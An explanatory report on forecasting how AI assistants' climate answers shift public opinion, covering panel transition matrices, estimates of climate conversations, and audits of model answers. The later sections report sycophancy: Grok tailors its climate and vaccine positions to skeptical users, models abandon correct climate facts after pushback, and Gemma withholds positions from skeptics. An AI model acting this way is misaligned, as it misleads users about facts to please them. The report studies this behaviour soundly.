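Edelmann and colleagues then measured how much answers changed, rather than whether they changed, on 609 questions from seven panels in five countries. Stable differences between people typically accounted for 55 to 70% of the variation in answers, temporary fluctuation and error for 22 to 37%, and lasting change for 3 to 8%. Because the method fits a straight line to each person's answers over time, it counts a belief that rises and then falls back as fluctuation.

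Climate beliefs may be somewhat more changeable than most. Kiley and Vaisey found more updating on prominent issues, but *The Slow Dawn of Climate-Change Awareness*, from the Carsey School of Public Policy, points out that their questions did not cover climate change. In the later study, questions about the environment and climate had a larger share of lasting change than those about religion, gender or politics.

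Even with twelve survey waves, researchers cannot always tell whether a person's attitude changed. Baldzuhn and colleagues found that, for some Germans, a quickly changing attitude explained the answers about as well as a stable attitude combined with careless answering.

Belief change also varies widely between people, which an average does not show. *Network-Normative Belief Updating in High-Dimensional Ideological Space* (2026) uses a British panel in which people marked their views on ten issues, including climate policy, on a slider. Most people's views moved very little between the two waves, but a few people's views moved a long way.

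### From a panel to a transition matrix

A transition matrix lists the probabilities that a member of each group will stay in that group or move to each of the others by the next survey. Researchers could build one for the six climate segments if panel members answered the segment questions in every survey. Palm and colleagues published one for three groups, here called skeptical (climate change is not happening or is exaggerated), undecided (more research is needed) and convinced (it is happening and calls for action). Their last row adds up to 101%, so the version below scales it to 100%.

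| Group in 2010 | Skeptical in 2014 | Undecided in 2014 | Convinced in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 77.4% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| Undecided | 25.2% | 56.0% | 18.8% |
| Convinced | 2.1% | 6.4% | 91.5% |

To project the groups forward, a forecaster multiplies each group's present share by the probabilities in its row, then adds up each column:

next share of group j = Σ_i (present share of group i) × (probability of moving from i to j)

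In 2014 the shares were 27.1% skeptical, 18.4% undecided and 54.5% convinced. If people went on moving at the same rates, the shares in 2018 would be:

- skeptical: 0.271 × 77.4 + 0.184 × 25.2 + 0.545 × 2.1 = 26.8%
- undecided: 0.271 × 19.1 + 0.184 × 56.0 + 0.545 × 6.4 = 19.0%
- convinced: 0.271 × 3.5 + 0.184 × 18.8 + 0.545 × 91.5 = 54.3%

No group changes by more than 0.6 points, although 19% of people change groups along the way.

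The published figures allow a check on the method's accuracy. Applying the matrix to the 2010 shares should give the 2014 shares, since both describe the same people. The result is 26.1% skeptical, but the published figure is 27.1%. Rounding, missing answers or a misprint could explain the difference, but a one-point error is large compared with the effects of AI answers that a forecaster is trying to estimate. If assistants raised an undecided person's chance of becoming convinced from 18.8% to 19.8%, the convinced share would grow by less than 0.2 points.

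Noise causes more trouble when the surveys are close together. In the stable population described earlier, 8% of people appear to switch sides between any two surveys because of response error. A forecaster who treated those errors as real changes and applied the quarterly matrix sixteen times would predict that 47% will have switched after four years, but a survey at that point would still show only 8%. It is safer to use waves about as far apart as the forecast period, or to correct the matrix for error first.

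A matrix also covers only the people in the panel. Over a long period, the forecaster has to add people who reach adulthood and remove people who die.

### The projection without AI

The transition matrix estimates how opinion would have changed without AI assistants. Without it, a forecaster could easily credit assistants with a change that was already under way. In New Zealand, belief that humans cause climate change rose by about 1.5 points a year before assistants existed, nine times the yearly effect in the earlier hypothetical example, where one adult in twenty asked an assistant about climate change. Opinion can also move the other way. Leiserowitz and colleagues recorded the fall in the Alarmed group in December 2022, when ChatGPT was only weeks old.

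Panels from before late 2022 contain no effect of AI assistants, but they reflect an older political climate. Some members of more recent panels already use assistants, so the matrix for this projection may already include part of the effect. A forecaster can run the projection with both sets of data and treat the difference between the results as uncertainty.

Party is the easiest influence to include, because a forecaster can use a separate matrix for each party. Of the Republicans who were undecided in 2010, 38% had become skeptical by 2014 and 11% had become convinced. Of the undecided Democrats, 12% had become skeptical and 49% convinced. These probabilities can change because they depend on what party leaders are telling their supporters. In Oklahoma, attitudes firmed slightly after Donald Trump's election in 2016.

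Party cues do not affect everyone equally. The Voter Study Group estimated that between 2011 and 2019, a Republican aged 20 in 2011 had a 31% chance of moving away from the belief that climate change is happening and a 20% chance of moving towards it. But the same Republican was more likely to move towards the belief that human activity causes climate change (30%) than away from it (19%), while a 70-year-old was more likely to move away. A matrix for belief in warming therefore cannot be used for beliefs about its causes.

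Weather seems to have little effect on climate beliefs. Palm and colleagues matched their panel to county records of temperature, drought and disasters. Hot summers, droughts and natural disasters had no detectable effect. Only warm winters did, with people 0.8 percentage points more likely to become more concerned for each degree Celsius above the local January average. In the Carsey School of Public Policy's series of 46 surveys from 2010 to 2020, acceptance of human-caused climate change rose slowly from about half to two-thirds, with at most brief blips after major hurricanes. The series does not rule out a gradual effect of many such events, because that would not show up as a jump.

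On the economy, the panels mainly measure people's priorities. On a five-point scale from protecting jobs to protecting the environment, each step towards the environment made a person 4.3 percentage points more likely to become more concerned about climate change. This does not show how a recession or rising prices would affect that concern. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, compared surveys from 2020 and 2024 in five European countries. It found that worries about security and the cost of living had made climate a slightly lower priority, and that skepticism about the causes of climate change had grown somewhat. The surveys used different people each time, so they cannot link an individual's finances to a change of mind. Forecasters can therefore only run several projections, for example with stable and with rising prices, and report the range.

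### What the panels do not record

None of these studies can show whether a person who changed their mind had asked an assistant about the climate. The 2010–2014 panel, the Oklahoma waves and the 2019 VOTER Survey all predate ChatGPT. The New Zealand study has continued, but *Ideological underpinnings of climate change beliefs* (Milfont, Sibley and Osborne, 2025) used data up to 2022 from 72,910 people, which is still too early. The German data extend into 2025, but Baldzuhn and colleagues' analysis does not include which respondents used an assistant or what it told them.

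A panel study would need more than the right questions to measure the effect of AI answers. If one adult in twenty asks an assistant about the climate in a year, a panel the size of Oklahoma's would include about 70 such people, too few to detect a small effect. They would also have chosen to ask, and interest in the subject is itself associated with changes of opinion. With a year or more between waves, researchers would miss an effect that fades within weeks.

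People also drop out of panels. The 2010–2014 panel kept 56% of its original members, and the German analysis covers 1,948 of the 4,250 people who answered at least once. If those who leave have less settled views, the remaining sample makes the public's views look more stable than they are.

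## How many people ask AI assistants about climate

Neither surveys of assistant use nor studies of chat logs give a figure for how many people ask assistants about climate change, so forecasters have to estimate it by combining these sources. The surveys show how many people use assistants, and the chat log studies give a rough idea of what they ask about.

### From adults to conversations

An exposure is one conversation in which a person receives an assistant's answer on climate change. The number of exposures in a year is

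exposures = adults × share who use assistants × share of users who look for information × share of those who ask about climate × climate conversations per asker

The forecaster then divides the total by product, because two assistants may answer the same question differently, and by segment.

In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, 49% said they use AI chatbots. Of these users, 86% search for information with them, which comes to 42% of all adults. Only 13% of adults get news from them. The 42% is the better starting point for estimating how many people ask about climate, since a person who wonders whether natural cycles explain the warming is not looking for news. For vaccines, a forecaster could start from the 20% of adults who get medical advice from chatbots.

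Use falls steeply with age. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a report on the same survey, puts it at 66% for adults under 30, 61% for those aged 30 to 49, 42% for those aged 50 to 64 and 23% for those 65 and older. About half of adults under 50 search for information with chatbots, compared with 20% of those 65 and older.

Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to use chatbots (49% and 50%, counting those who lean towards each party), so if more Democrats than Republicans ask about climate, the reason is interest rather than access. Republicans who use chatbots are probably younger than those who don't, and young Republicans are more likely than older ones to want action on climate. A forecaster who assumes Republican chatbot users hold the average Republican's beliefs will overestimate their initial skepticism.

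These figures are ten months old, and the share of adults who use ChatGPT had risen from 34% to 44% in the year before the survey.

### Which assistants people use

| Assistant | Share of US adults who use it, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% |
| Gemini | 24% |
| Copilot | 17% |
| Meta AI | 14% |
| Grok | 8% |
| Claude | 6% |

The six products' shares add up to 113% of adults, more than twice the 49% who use any chatbot, because many people use several. The average chatbot user uses about 2.3 of the six (113/49). At least 19% of adults use both ChatGPT and Gemini, since the shares for those two add up to 19 points more than the share who use any chatbot (44 + 24 − 49 = 19). A forecaster who added up the shares would count these people twice.

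Pew Research Center asked everyone in the survey about ChatGPT, but asked half the sample about Gemini, Meta AI and Grok and the other half about Copilot and Claude. No one was asked about both Gemini and Copilot, for example, so the number of people who use both is unknown.

Reach also differs from volume. A person who opens Copilot once a month and ChatGPT ten times a day counts once for each. In Pew's survey ChatGPT has 2.6 times as many users as Copilot, but according to an estimate for April 2025 that Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, cite, it was receiving more than ten times as many visitors. To divide climate conversations among products, a forecaster would need

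share of product p = (users of p × climate conversations per user of p) / (the same product summed over all assistants)

No public source gives the number of climate conversations per user for any of the six assistants. Until one does, a forecaster could assume that most climate conversations happen on ChatGPT and test how much the forecast changes if only half do.

### What chat logs show about topics

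In the largest study of topics, from OpenAI, Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. They took one message from each and had a language model sort it into one of 24 categories. No researcher read the messages. Seeking information made up 24% of use by the end of the period, up from 14% a year earlier. But none of the categories is climate, science or politics. A question about the causes of warming would probably count as "specific info", or could count as tutoring, which made up 10% of messages, if a student asked it.

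Anthropic's published data on the use of Claude are more detailed, with nearly 1,200 topics. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used the release for April and May 2026 and found that politics and public records made up about 0.5% of US conversations, ranking 66th of 189 broader topics, level with home furnishing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a later Anthropic sample of 250,000 US conversations from September 2026, in which 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Different definitions can explain this elevenfold difference, since the earlier figure counts conversations mainly about politics, while the later one includes any that touch on a much wider range of subjects. The coming midterm elections cannot explain it, because conversations about elections or voting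 made up only 0.51% of the September sample.

Outsiders can apply their own definition to public collections of chats. Zu (2026) analyzed 4.30 million conversations from three such collections in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*. WildChat holds chats with free ChatGPT services whose users agreed to publication, LMSYS-Chat comes from a site where people compare models, and ShareChat consists of conversations that people made public through share links. A language model flagged user messages that dealt with government or public policy, including requests for help with official forms. In a check against 3,000 hand-coded messages, it found 92% of the political ones, but 23% of the messages it flagged were not political, so the resulting political shares are probably somewhat too high.

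Velez and colleagues looked at narrower subjects. They built their own assistant, recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and recorded 202,521 conversations over eight weeks.

| Conversations | Period | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, US | April–May 2026 | Mainly about politics or public records | 0.5% |
| Claude, US | September 2026 | Touches on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
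| WildChat | 2023–2025 | At least one political message | 3.3% |
| LMSYS-Chat | 2023 | At least one political message | 3.9% |
| ShareChat | 2023–2025 | At least one political message | 18.7% |
| Voters' research assistant | August–September 2026 | Midterm elections | 0.74% |
| Voters' research assistant | August–September 2026 | War in Iran | 0.7% |
| Voters' research assistant | August–September 2026 | Immigration | 0.3% |
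| Voters' research assistant | August–September 2026 | Abortion | 0.04% |

ShareChat is the outlier because people choose which conversations to share, and a political argument is more worth sharing than a rewritten email. The political share also varies by location, and in North America it is 2.3% for WildChat.

Long conversations are more likely to become political. In WildChat, 2.6% of conversations with a single user message are political, compared with 12.4% of those with eleven or more. A method that classifies one message per conversation, like OpenAI's, will often miss a subject that comes up halfway through.

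The only estimate of the share of chatbot prompts about science is old and weak. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) sorted prompts that people had posted on Twitter, and 5.8% were requests for information about science or technology. The estimate is weak because people post prompts they find clever or funny, and because the category includes questions about gadgets.

### Why surveys and logs disagree

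A yes-or-no survey question about asking chatbots about climate would miss occasional askers, who may well be the majority. People may not remember a single question they asked months ago, or may not think it worth mentioning. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that 25% of US adults in August 2025 said they get news from chatbots at least rarely. Six months later, when Pew asked a yes-or-no question, only 13% said they use chatbots to get news. Chatbot use was growing, so the true share is unlikely to have halved. The August survey let respondents choose "rarely", and 16% did. Many of them would presumably answer "no" to a yes-or-no question.

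Others read AI answers without thinking of them as AI answers. In the February survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, a larger share than use chatbots, and another 10% were not sure whether they did. These summaries don't belong in the exposure count because they are not conversations. They still affect the comparison, because without an assistant, a person who wonders about natural cycles might type the question into a search engine and read an AI summary instead of a newspaper article.

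How often people use assistants is another source of error. In Pew's February survey, 4% of all adults said they use chatbots "almost constantly", 12% more than once a day, 8% about once a day, 10% a few times a week and 15% less often. If these answers mean, in order, ten, three and one conversations a day, three a week and one a month, the average user has about 660 conversations a year. Nearly half of the total comes from the 4% who answered "almost constantly", so the estimate depends heavily on what they meant by it.

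Logs suggest fewer conversations. Velez and colleagues recorded about eight per participant per week, or about 420 a year, although they paid people for each week with at least ten. (Participants may have used other assistants too.) OpenAI reported 18 billion messages a week from 700 million weekly users in July 2025, or about 26 messages per user a week. At four to eight messages per conversation, that is 170 to 340 conversations a year. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their complete histories. Some went back three years, and the average history held 162 conversations.

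In their logs, companies count accounts rather than people, and one person can have several accounts. Chatterji and colleagues left out people who were not logged in, users who had opted out of model training, and conversations that users had deleted. Their data include a rough age group and a country, but not political party or views on climate. The conversations seldom supply this information either. Zu found that users stated an opinion in only 8% of WildChat's political conversations.

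The biggest difficulty is that a small number of people hold most of the conversations. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, the median user had 60, and a quarter of users had at least 193. Suppose one person has 820 conversations in a year, nine others have 20 each, and nine of these 1,000 conversations are about climate. The climate share is 0.9% whether the nine light users asked once each, in which case 90% of the group received an answer, or the heavy user asked nine times, in which case 10% did.

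### A range for climate

None of these studies reports a share for climate change, but we can use their figures to set rough limits. The 0.04% share for abortion is a reasonable lower limit, because people have more occasions to ask about climate, including homework. A reasonable upper limit is 0.5%, the share for all of politics and public records on Claude. A middle value is about 0.15%, close to the geometric mean of the two limits. All three estimates are for conversations mainly about climate change, so a rancher's question about drought would not count unless warming became the subject.

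The log shares cover all conversations, including those of people who use assistants only to write emails. A forecaster should therefore multiply them by the 49% who use chatbots. Multiplying by the 42% who search for information would adjust for other uses twice.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations per user per year | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Share about climate | 0.04% | 0.15% | 0.5% |
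| Climate conversations per user per year | 0.04 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Climate conversations per 100 adults | 2 | 15 | 98 |
| Adults who ask, at three conversations each | 0.7% | 5% | 33% |

The last row depends on a guess about how many climate conversations each asker has. If the middle case's conversations were spread randomly among users, about 26% of users, or 13% of adults, would have at least one. If each asker had three, the share would be 5% of adults, as in the earlier hypothetical example. The high case would mean that roughly as many adults ask an assistant about climate change as discuss it more than rarely with family and friends. That seems too many, although asking an assistant is easier than raising the subject with people. A sensible working range is 2% to 15% of adults a year, and forecasters should use the whole range in the calculation.

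The same total can also come from different mixes of people. If 10% of the Alarmed, who were 26% of adults in 2024, and 3% of everyone else ask, the overall figure is still about 5%, but the Alarmed make up more than half of the askers.

Researchers could fairly easily measure the share of conversations about climate instead of guessing it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups wrote questions about conversations, Claude answered them for samples of about 250,000 conversations, and the groups received only counts and summaries. If the true climate share were 0.15%, a sample that size would contain about 375 climate conversations, enough to estimate the share to within about a tenth of its value. The question would need a "not about climate" option, because Anthropic warns that Claude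 will find something in every conversation if the question requires it. The result would apply only to Claude, which 6% of adults use, so a national estimate would also require OpenAI to run the same count. Both companies should sample the whole year, because topics vary by month. Tax questions made up 0.34% of US Claude conversations in April 2026 and 0.14% in May, and interest in climate may rise during heat waves.

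### Joining usage to opinion

Researchers have to connect usage with survey answers to learn whether the Alarmed or the Doubtful had the climate conversations. Even an exact count of the conversations would not show this.

The most direct way to measure how many people ask AI assistants about climate is to ask panel members to donate their chat histories. ChatGPT users can download theirs, and Europeans have a legal right to their data. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used that right to collect histories and joined them to a survey of the same people. Members of a climate panel would already have answered the segment questions several times, so researchers could see who asked about climate, how they worded their questions, and what the assistant replied.

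Many people decline to donate their chat histories. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), a study of paid online survey workers, 767 of 2,884 eligible participants (27%) completed the study and donated their ChatGPT history. The follow-up required a second donated record and ended with 425 participants. At the 27% rate, a panel of 10,000 adults with 4,900 chatbot users would yield about 1,300 histories. If a tenth of users ask about climate in a year, about 130 of those histories would come from people who asked about it, and these would be divided among six segments.

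People who donate their chat histories also differ from those who don't. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that users of the chatbot service Character.AI were more likely to donate if they had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves, and less likely if they used them more intensively. Donated histories may therefore underrepresent heavy users, whom samples of messages overrepresent. The researchers corrected for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's probability of donating and uses it to adjust the main analysis. The correction is most reliable when something affects donation but not the outcome, such as a randomly varied payment for donating. In a climate study, the Dismissive might donate less often because they distrust climate researchers.

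The privacy risk is greater than in an ordinary survey, because a full history can contain illnesses, debts and other people's secrets. Removing names may not be enough. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines what such logs still reveal. Its data link the ChatGPT, Google and YouTube histories that 212 people in India provided to a detailed survey of the same people. Search histories would be valuable for a climate forecast because they show what people read when they don't ask an assistant, but they also make people easier to identify. Researchers should at least tell panel members exactly which records they will link. In the study of survey workers, the follow-up consent form mentioned a link to earlier research records but didn't name the chat histories.

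A safer version leaves the history on the participant's own computer. In *GPTFootprint* (2025), participants ran a small program that counted their ChatGPT queries, and they reported only the total. A similar program could count conversations that mention climate change. Researchers would learn how often each panel member asked, but not what the assistant answered. A keyword search would also miss a rancher who writes only about "these dry years".

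Companies could also link their records to a survey without either side seeing the other's data. Chatterji and colleagues did this with employment records for about 130,000 ChatGPT users. They used a "data clean room", a system that runs only approved calculations and returns only totals. Each reported group had to contain at least 100 users to protect individuals, but that rule would leave out the smaller climate segments. If 5% of a 10,000-member panel asked about climate, only about 35 of those 500 people would be Dismissive (7% of adults in 2008), even if the Dismissive asked as often as everyone else. The panel would have to be about three times as large, or researchers would have to merge the Dismissive with the Doubtful. Such a study also needs the cooperation of the company, which has an interest in the result.

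Matching averages by region or age carries the least privacy risk and needs no new consent. Researchers would compare each state's share of climate conversations with its estimated segment sizes. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* shows that state data can detect a change, since political conversations rose by about 20% in states with primary elections in May 2026, compared with states that voted later. But only eight of the eleven states with May primaries had enough political conversations for Anthropic to publish data for both months, and more states would be missing for a subject a third as common.

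State averages also cannot show which residents are asking. Climate conversations might be most frequent in states with many Alarmed adults because the Alarmed ask more, or because doubters who live there want to check what their neighbors tell them. Averages for age groups have the same problem. Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study, so researchers cannot follow the same users to see whether they changed their minds after asking.

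A climate panel could combine the cheaper methods. Every member would answer a question about recent use, those willing would run the counting program, and a small, well-paid group would donate full histories. Researchers could then use the full histories to estimate how many conversations the program misses, and use the program's counts to estimate how many go unreported in the survey.

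## How far climate answers change with the person asking

Researchers run audits to find out whether assistants answer climate doubters differently from people who accept the consensus position. They pose as different users, ask the same question and compare the replies. Audits are needed because a count of climate conversations doesn't show what assistants tell people in them.

### How an answer becomes personal

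Users often state their views in the conversation. The app sends the whole conversation back to the model with each new message, so a remark about natural climate cycles can still affect an answer ten messages later. With stored memory, the app saves details from earlier conversations and adds them to the text the model reads. Users can also write custom instructions once, such as "I ranch cattle and I don't like lectures", and the app adds them to every conversation.

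A model can also infer traits that the user never stated. If a rancher complains about federal regulators, the model may infer that he is conservative, and therefore that he doubts climate science. The second inference would often be wrong for young Republicans.

In all these cases the model has text about the user before it answers, so auditors can simulate each case with a script. The size of the effect may still differ between cases. People write custom instructions as requests, which a model may follow more closely than a passing remark. A stored memory may reduce a mixed opinion to one line.

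### Why training on human approval favors agreement

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes how training makes assistants responsive to a user's views. The assistant writes four to nine answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings, and developers tune the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the assistant learns to agree with its users.

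Even a slight preference can produce a strong habit. Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over an equally good one 55% of the time. In the usual mathematical model of such choices, the agreeing answer then scores ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, higher. Tuning multiplies the odds that the assistant agrees by

e^(score difference / β)

where β measures how strongly the developer holds the model to its original behavior. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold.

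Training for a friendly tone can have a similar effect. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer and evaluated more than 400,000 responses. The warmer models were more sycophantic, and their error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims. A developer who only wants to tailor the wording of an answer could therefore unintentionally change the position it takes.

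Developers can counteract a model's tendency to agree with users through written rules and feedback that rewards accuracy. Timoneda expects them to do this more on some topics than others. Agreeing with a user about pizza toppings doesn't hurt a company. A firm answer on climate change is easy to defend with evidence, while almost any clear answer on abortion can look partisan.

### An audit of six models

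To test this, Timoneda preregistered the design, then ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six models in July 2026. Of these, 1,800 were about climate change, and the rest covered abortion, Catalan independence, Nazism and pineapple on pizza.

In most of the climate conversations, the scripted user first sent seven messages that revealed a view on climate change. Strong skeptics called man-made climate change "basically a hoax", and moderate skeptics suspected natural cycles. Undecided users said they heard strong claims on both sides. Moderately accepting users thought humans probably play a big role but doubted climate change is an emergency, and strongly accepting users called it a serious crisis. All of them then asked whether climate change is mainly caused by humans and a serious threat, and pressed twice for a direct answer without hinting at which answer they wanted. A sixth group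 asked the question without any introduction. Each model had 50 conversations with each type of user.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored the answers from 0 (warming is a hoax) to 10 (mainly human-caused and a serious threat). An answer that accepted the human cause but played down the danger scored 6 or 7. If the model being tested declined to give its own view, or described both sides without adopting either, the answer counted as a refusal and received no score.

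| Model | No view revealed | Strongly skeptical user | Strongly accepting user | Mirroring slope | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 10.00 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 9.84 | 9.82 | 9.94 | 0.02 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 | 0.03 | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 10.00 | 9.47 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 16% |
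| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 9.64 | 6.78 | 8.35 | 0.56 | 0% |

GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave almost the same position on climate to strong skeptics as to users who strongly accepted climate change. The models were able to adapt, since all six followed the user's taste on pizza. On abortion, GPT-5.5's average ranged from 4.8 for strongly conservative users to 8.4 for strongly liberal ones, on a scale where 10 means legal in all cases. An audit of a model's answers on abortion would therefore be a poor guide to its answers on climate.

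Grok answered everyone, but its position changed with the person asking. Most of its answers to skeptics accepted that humans cause the warming but played down how serious it is. In the two skeptical groups, 22% and 31% of the answers called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. This distinction matters for a forecast because a person who believed a milder answer would still tell Pew that warming is mostly human-caused, but might worry less, which could move them to another climate segment.

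Gemma took a position in only 52% and 58% of its answers to the two groups of skeptics, compared with at least 96% for all other users. When it did take a position, it mostly kept to the consensus.

A further 5,400 answers about vaccines, which only GPT-5.5 scored, showed a similar pattern. On a scale where 10 means that vaccines are safe and effective, Grok's answers averaged 5.2 for strong skeptics and 3.7 for moderate skeptics. Its answers to users who had revealed nothing scored 7.0, which was also lower than on climate. Claude did not mirror users' views at all. Gemma refused to answer strong skeptics 47% of the time.

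The scores seem reliable enough to detect differences as large as Grok's. Timoneda dropped the 11% of climate answers that the two judges classified differently, and the main results hold with either judge alone. However, the only comparison with a human coder used pilot answers about abortion. The judges scored 145 of these, and their scores correlated with the human's at 0.74.

### The mirroring slope

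The mirroring slope is how far an assistant's stated position moves towards the user's for each step in the user's revealed view. Timoneda numbered the five types of user from −2 (strongly skeptical) to +2 (strongly accepting) and fitted a regression:

position = a + b × user's view + c × number of times the user has pressed

The mirroring slope, b, is 0.01 for GPT-5.5, so the fitted line rises 0.04 points over the four steps from one extreme to the other. For Grok, b is 0.56, and the line rises 2.2 points.

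But the actual difference between Grok's answers to the two extreme groups is only 1.57 points (8.35 − 6.78), because the regression also uses the groups in between. With five groups of equal size, the slope is

b = [2 × (strongly accepting − strongly skeptical) + (moderately accepting − moderately skeptical)] / 10

Putting in 0.56 and 1.57 gives a difference of about 2.5 points between the two moderate groups. This is approximate because the groups were not exactly equal after the exclusions, but it suggests that Grok adapted more to moderate views than to extreme ones. The vaccine scores suggest the same, since moderate skeptics got the lower average. A forecaster who used only the slope would miss this pattern, which could matter because someone who suspects natural cycles is easier to persuade in either direction than someone who calls warming a hoax.

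The slope doesn't show everything that changed in Grok's answers. Strongly accepting users received a lower position (8.35) than users who had revealed nothing (9.64), although mirroring should have given them a higher one. Something else about the longer conversations lowered the score, possibly the user's talk of elections. The comparison also understates the drop, because the 9.64 is an average of first answers, while the other figures also include the two answers that followed the user's requests to be direct. Each request moved Grok's position about 0.85 points towards the consensus. If that held for strong skeptics, the first answer they received averaged only about 5.9, and many people would stop there in ordinary use.

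Gemma's slope depends on how the researcher treats refusals. It is 0.20 among the answers that took a position. If each refusal counts as 5, assuming readers conclude from it that the two sides are equally credible, the slope rises to 0.69 and exceeds Grok's. The right figure for a forecast depends on what skeptics conclude from a refusal, which an audit cannot measure.

### Revealing a view and contesting an answer

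*Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report published by UNESCO and University College London in November 2026, seems to contradict these results. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), researchers disputed correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. Every model changed some of its correct answers, and some eventually agreed that carbon dioxide is not the main cause of the warming. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under this sustained pressure.

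Kitson (2026) reports in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* that the models answered about 90% of neutral questions correctly before users challenged them. A fall of 31 to 35 points from that level would mean that the models abandoned somewhat more than a third of their correct answers. About eight in ten of the changes came at the first sign of disagreement, so one plain objection, without false credentials or invented evidence, would have been enough to lower accuracy by 25 to 28 points.

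Both sets of results can be true, because the users did different things. Timoneda's skeptics revealed their views before they asked, and never told the model that its answer was wrong. They pressed it to be direct, which moved its position towards the consensus. The users in the UNESCO test told the model that it had made a mistake. Developers want models to accept corrections when they make mistakes, but a model that can't tell a valid correction from a false one may accept both. In SycEval, an older test that United Nations University summarizes, pushback led three models to replace a wrong answer with a right one in 44% of cases, and a right answer with a wrong one in 15%.

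The questions also differed. The broad claim that humans cause dangerous warming appears in many texts, and a model can keep affirming it while changing its answer on a detail. The UNESCO researchers marked answers right or wrong, so a single changed detail could lower the score by a full point. On Timoneda's scale, the same conversation might still have scored 9 or 10.

The length of the argument probably matters too. Timoneda cites a 2026 study by Nogueira and colleagues in which arguing over several turns produced two to three times as much sycophancy as asking a direct question. Researchers would have to run both scripts on the same models with the same questions to separate these explanations.

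A doubter who asks one question and leaves is close to Timoneda's skeptics, while one who argues back is closer to the UNESCO users. A forecast based on only one of these audits would therefore be wrong for part of the public. People who argue back are also likely to be those who already disagree with the consensus. If so, the answers they get after arguing widen the distance between groups, even when the assistant's first answer is the same for everyone.

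### Guessing climate views from other beliefs

The campaign group Global Witness tested whether an assistant guesses a person's climate views from unrelated beliefs, which neither audit did. For *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), it created two users who said nothing about climate. One disliked scientists, believed that vaccines were dangerous and Covid-19 wasn't real, and preferred online influencers as sources. The other held the opposite views and trusted institutions and mainstream media. Both asked ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok the same seven questions around the time of the COP30 climate conference in November 2025.

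Grok's answers changed most between the two users. It gave the conventional user reasonable climate information, but gave the conspiratorial user answers that described the climate crisis as uncertain and recommended well-known climate deniers as truth-tellers. ChatGPT gave the conspiratorial user the scientific consensus and also listed some deniers, with warnings that other scientists dispute their claims. Meta AI gave both users much the same answers.

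Scoring a reply by its stated position can miss part of its influence. ChatGPT's stated position stayed close to the consensus, so its reply might have scored as high on Timoneda's scale as one without the list of names. But the conspiratorial user now had names to look up, and what they read afterwards could affect them more than the answer did.

The test supports the finding that Grok adapts more than ChatGPT, but it is too small to provide numbers for a forecast. It covers 42 main answers, from three chatbots, two users and seven questions, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. None of the questions was directly about what causes warming. The conspiratorial user also said they preferred influencers, so a chatbot that recommended some was partly following a request. The test therefore cannot show how much of the change came from the chatbots inferring the user's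 climate views.

Such inferences may also be wrong. In the Australian study described earlier, the people most skeptical of climate change tended to be enthusiastic about COVID-19 vaccines. An assistant that treats doubt about vaccines as a sign of doubt about climate change could give misleading climate answers to people who accept climate change.

Timoneda found some evidence of similar guesswork in a larger sample. After the abortion conversations, the scripted users asked about gun control for the first time. Only Grok's answers about guns varied with the user's view on abortion. Grok replied with just "yes" to free access to guns in 35% of its answers to strong opponents of abortion, and never to supporters of abortion rights. The 35% is based on only 46 answers, and the overall association was no longer statistically significant when Claude was the only judge.

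*How identity and opinion shape political sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined political labels and opinions separately and, according to Timoneda's summary, found that they shift answers in different ways. An assistant might respond differently to "I'm a Republican" than to "I think it's natural cycles". The climate users in Timoneda's study stated opinions but no party, so the mirroring slopes estimated from them do not apply to people who reveal only a party.

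### From test models to consumer apps

Timoneda accessed GPT-5.5, Claude and Grok through developer interfaces, which give programmers direct access to a model, and ran the other three on local computers. The apps that most people use add hidden instructions, and may add web search, safety filters and stored memory. Any of these could make climate answers firmer or more accommodating. Gemma, which anyone can download, is a different model from the one in Google's Gemini app. Copilot and Meta AI were not in the study. Global Witness used the consumer products, but with new accounts that had almost no history.

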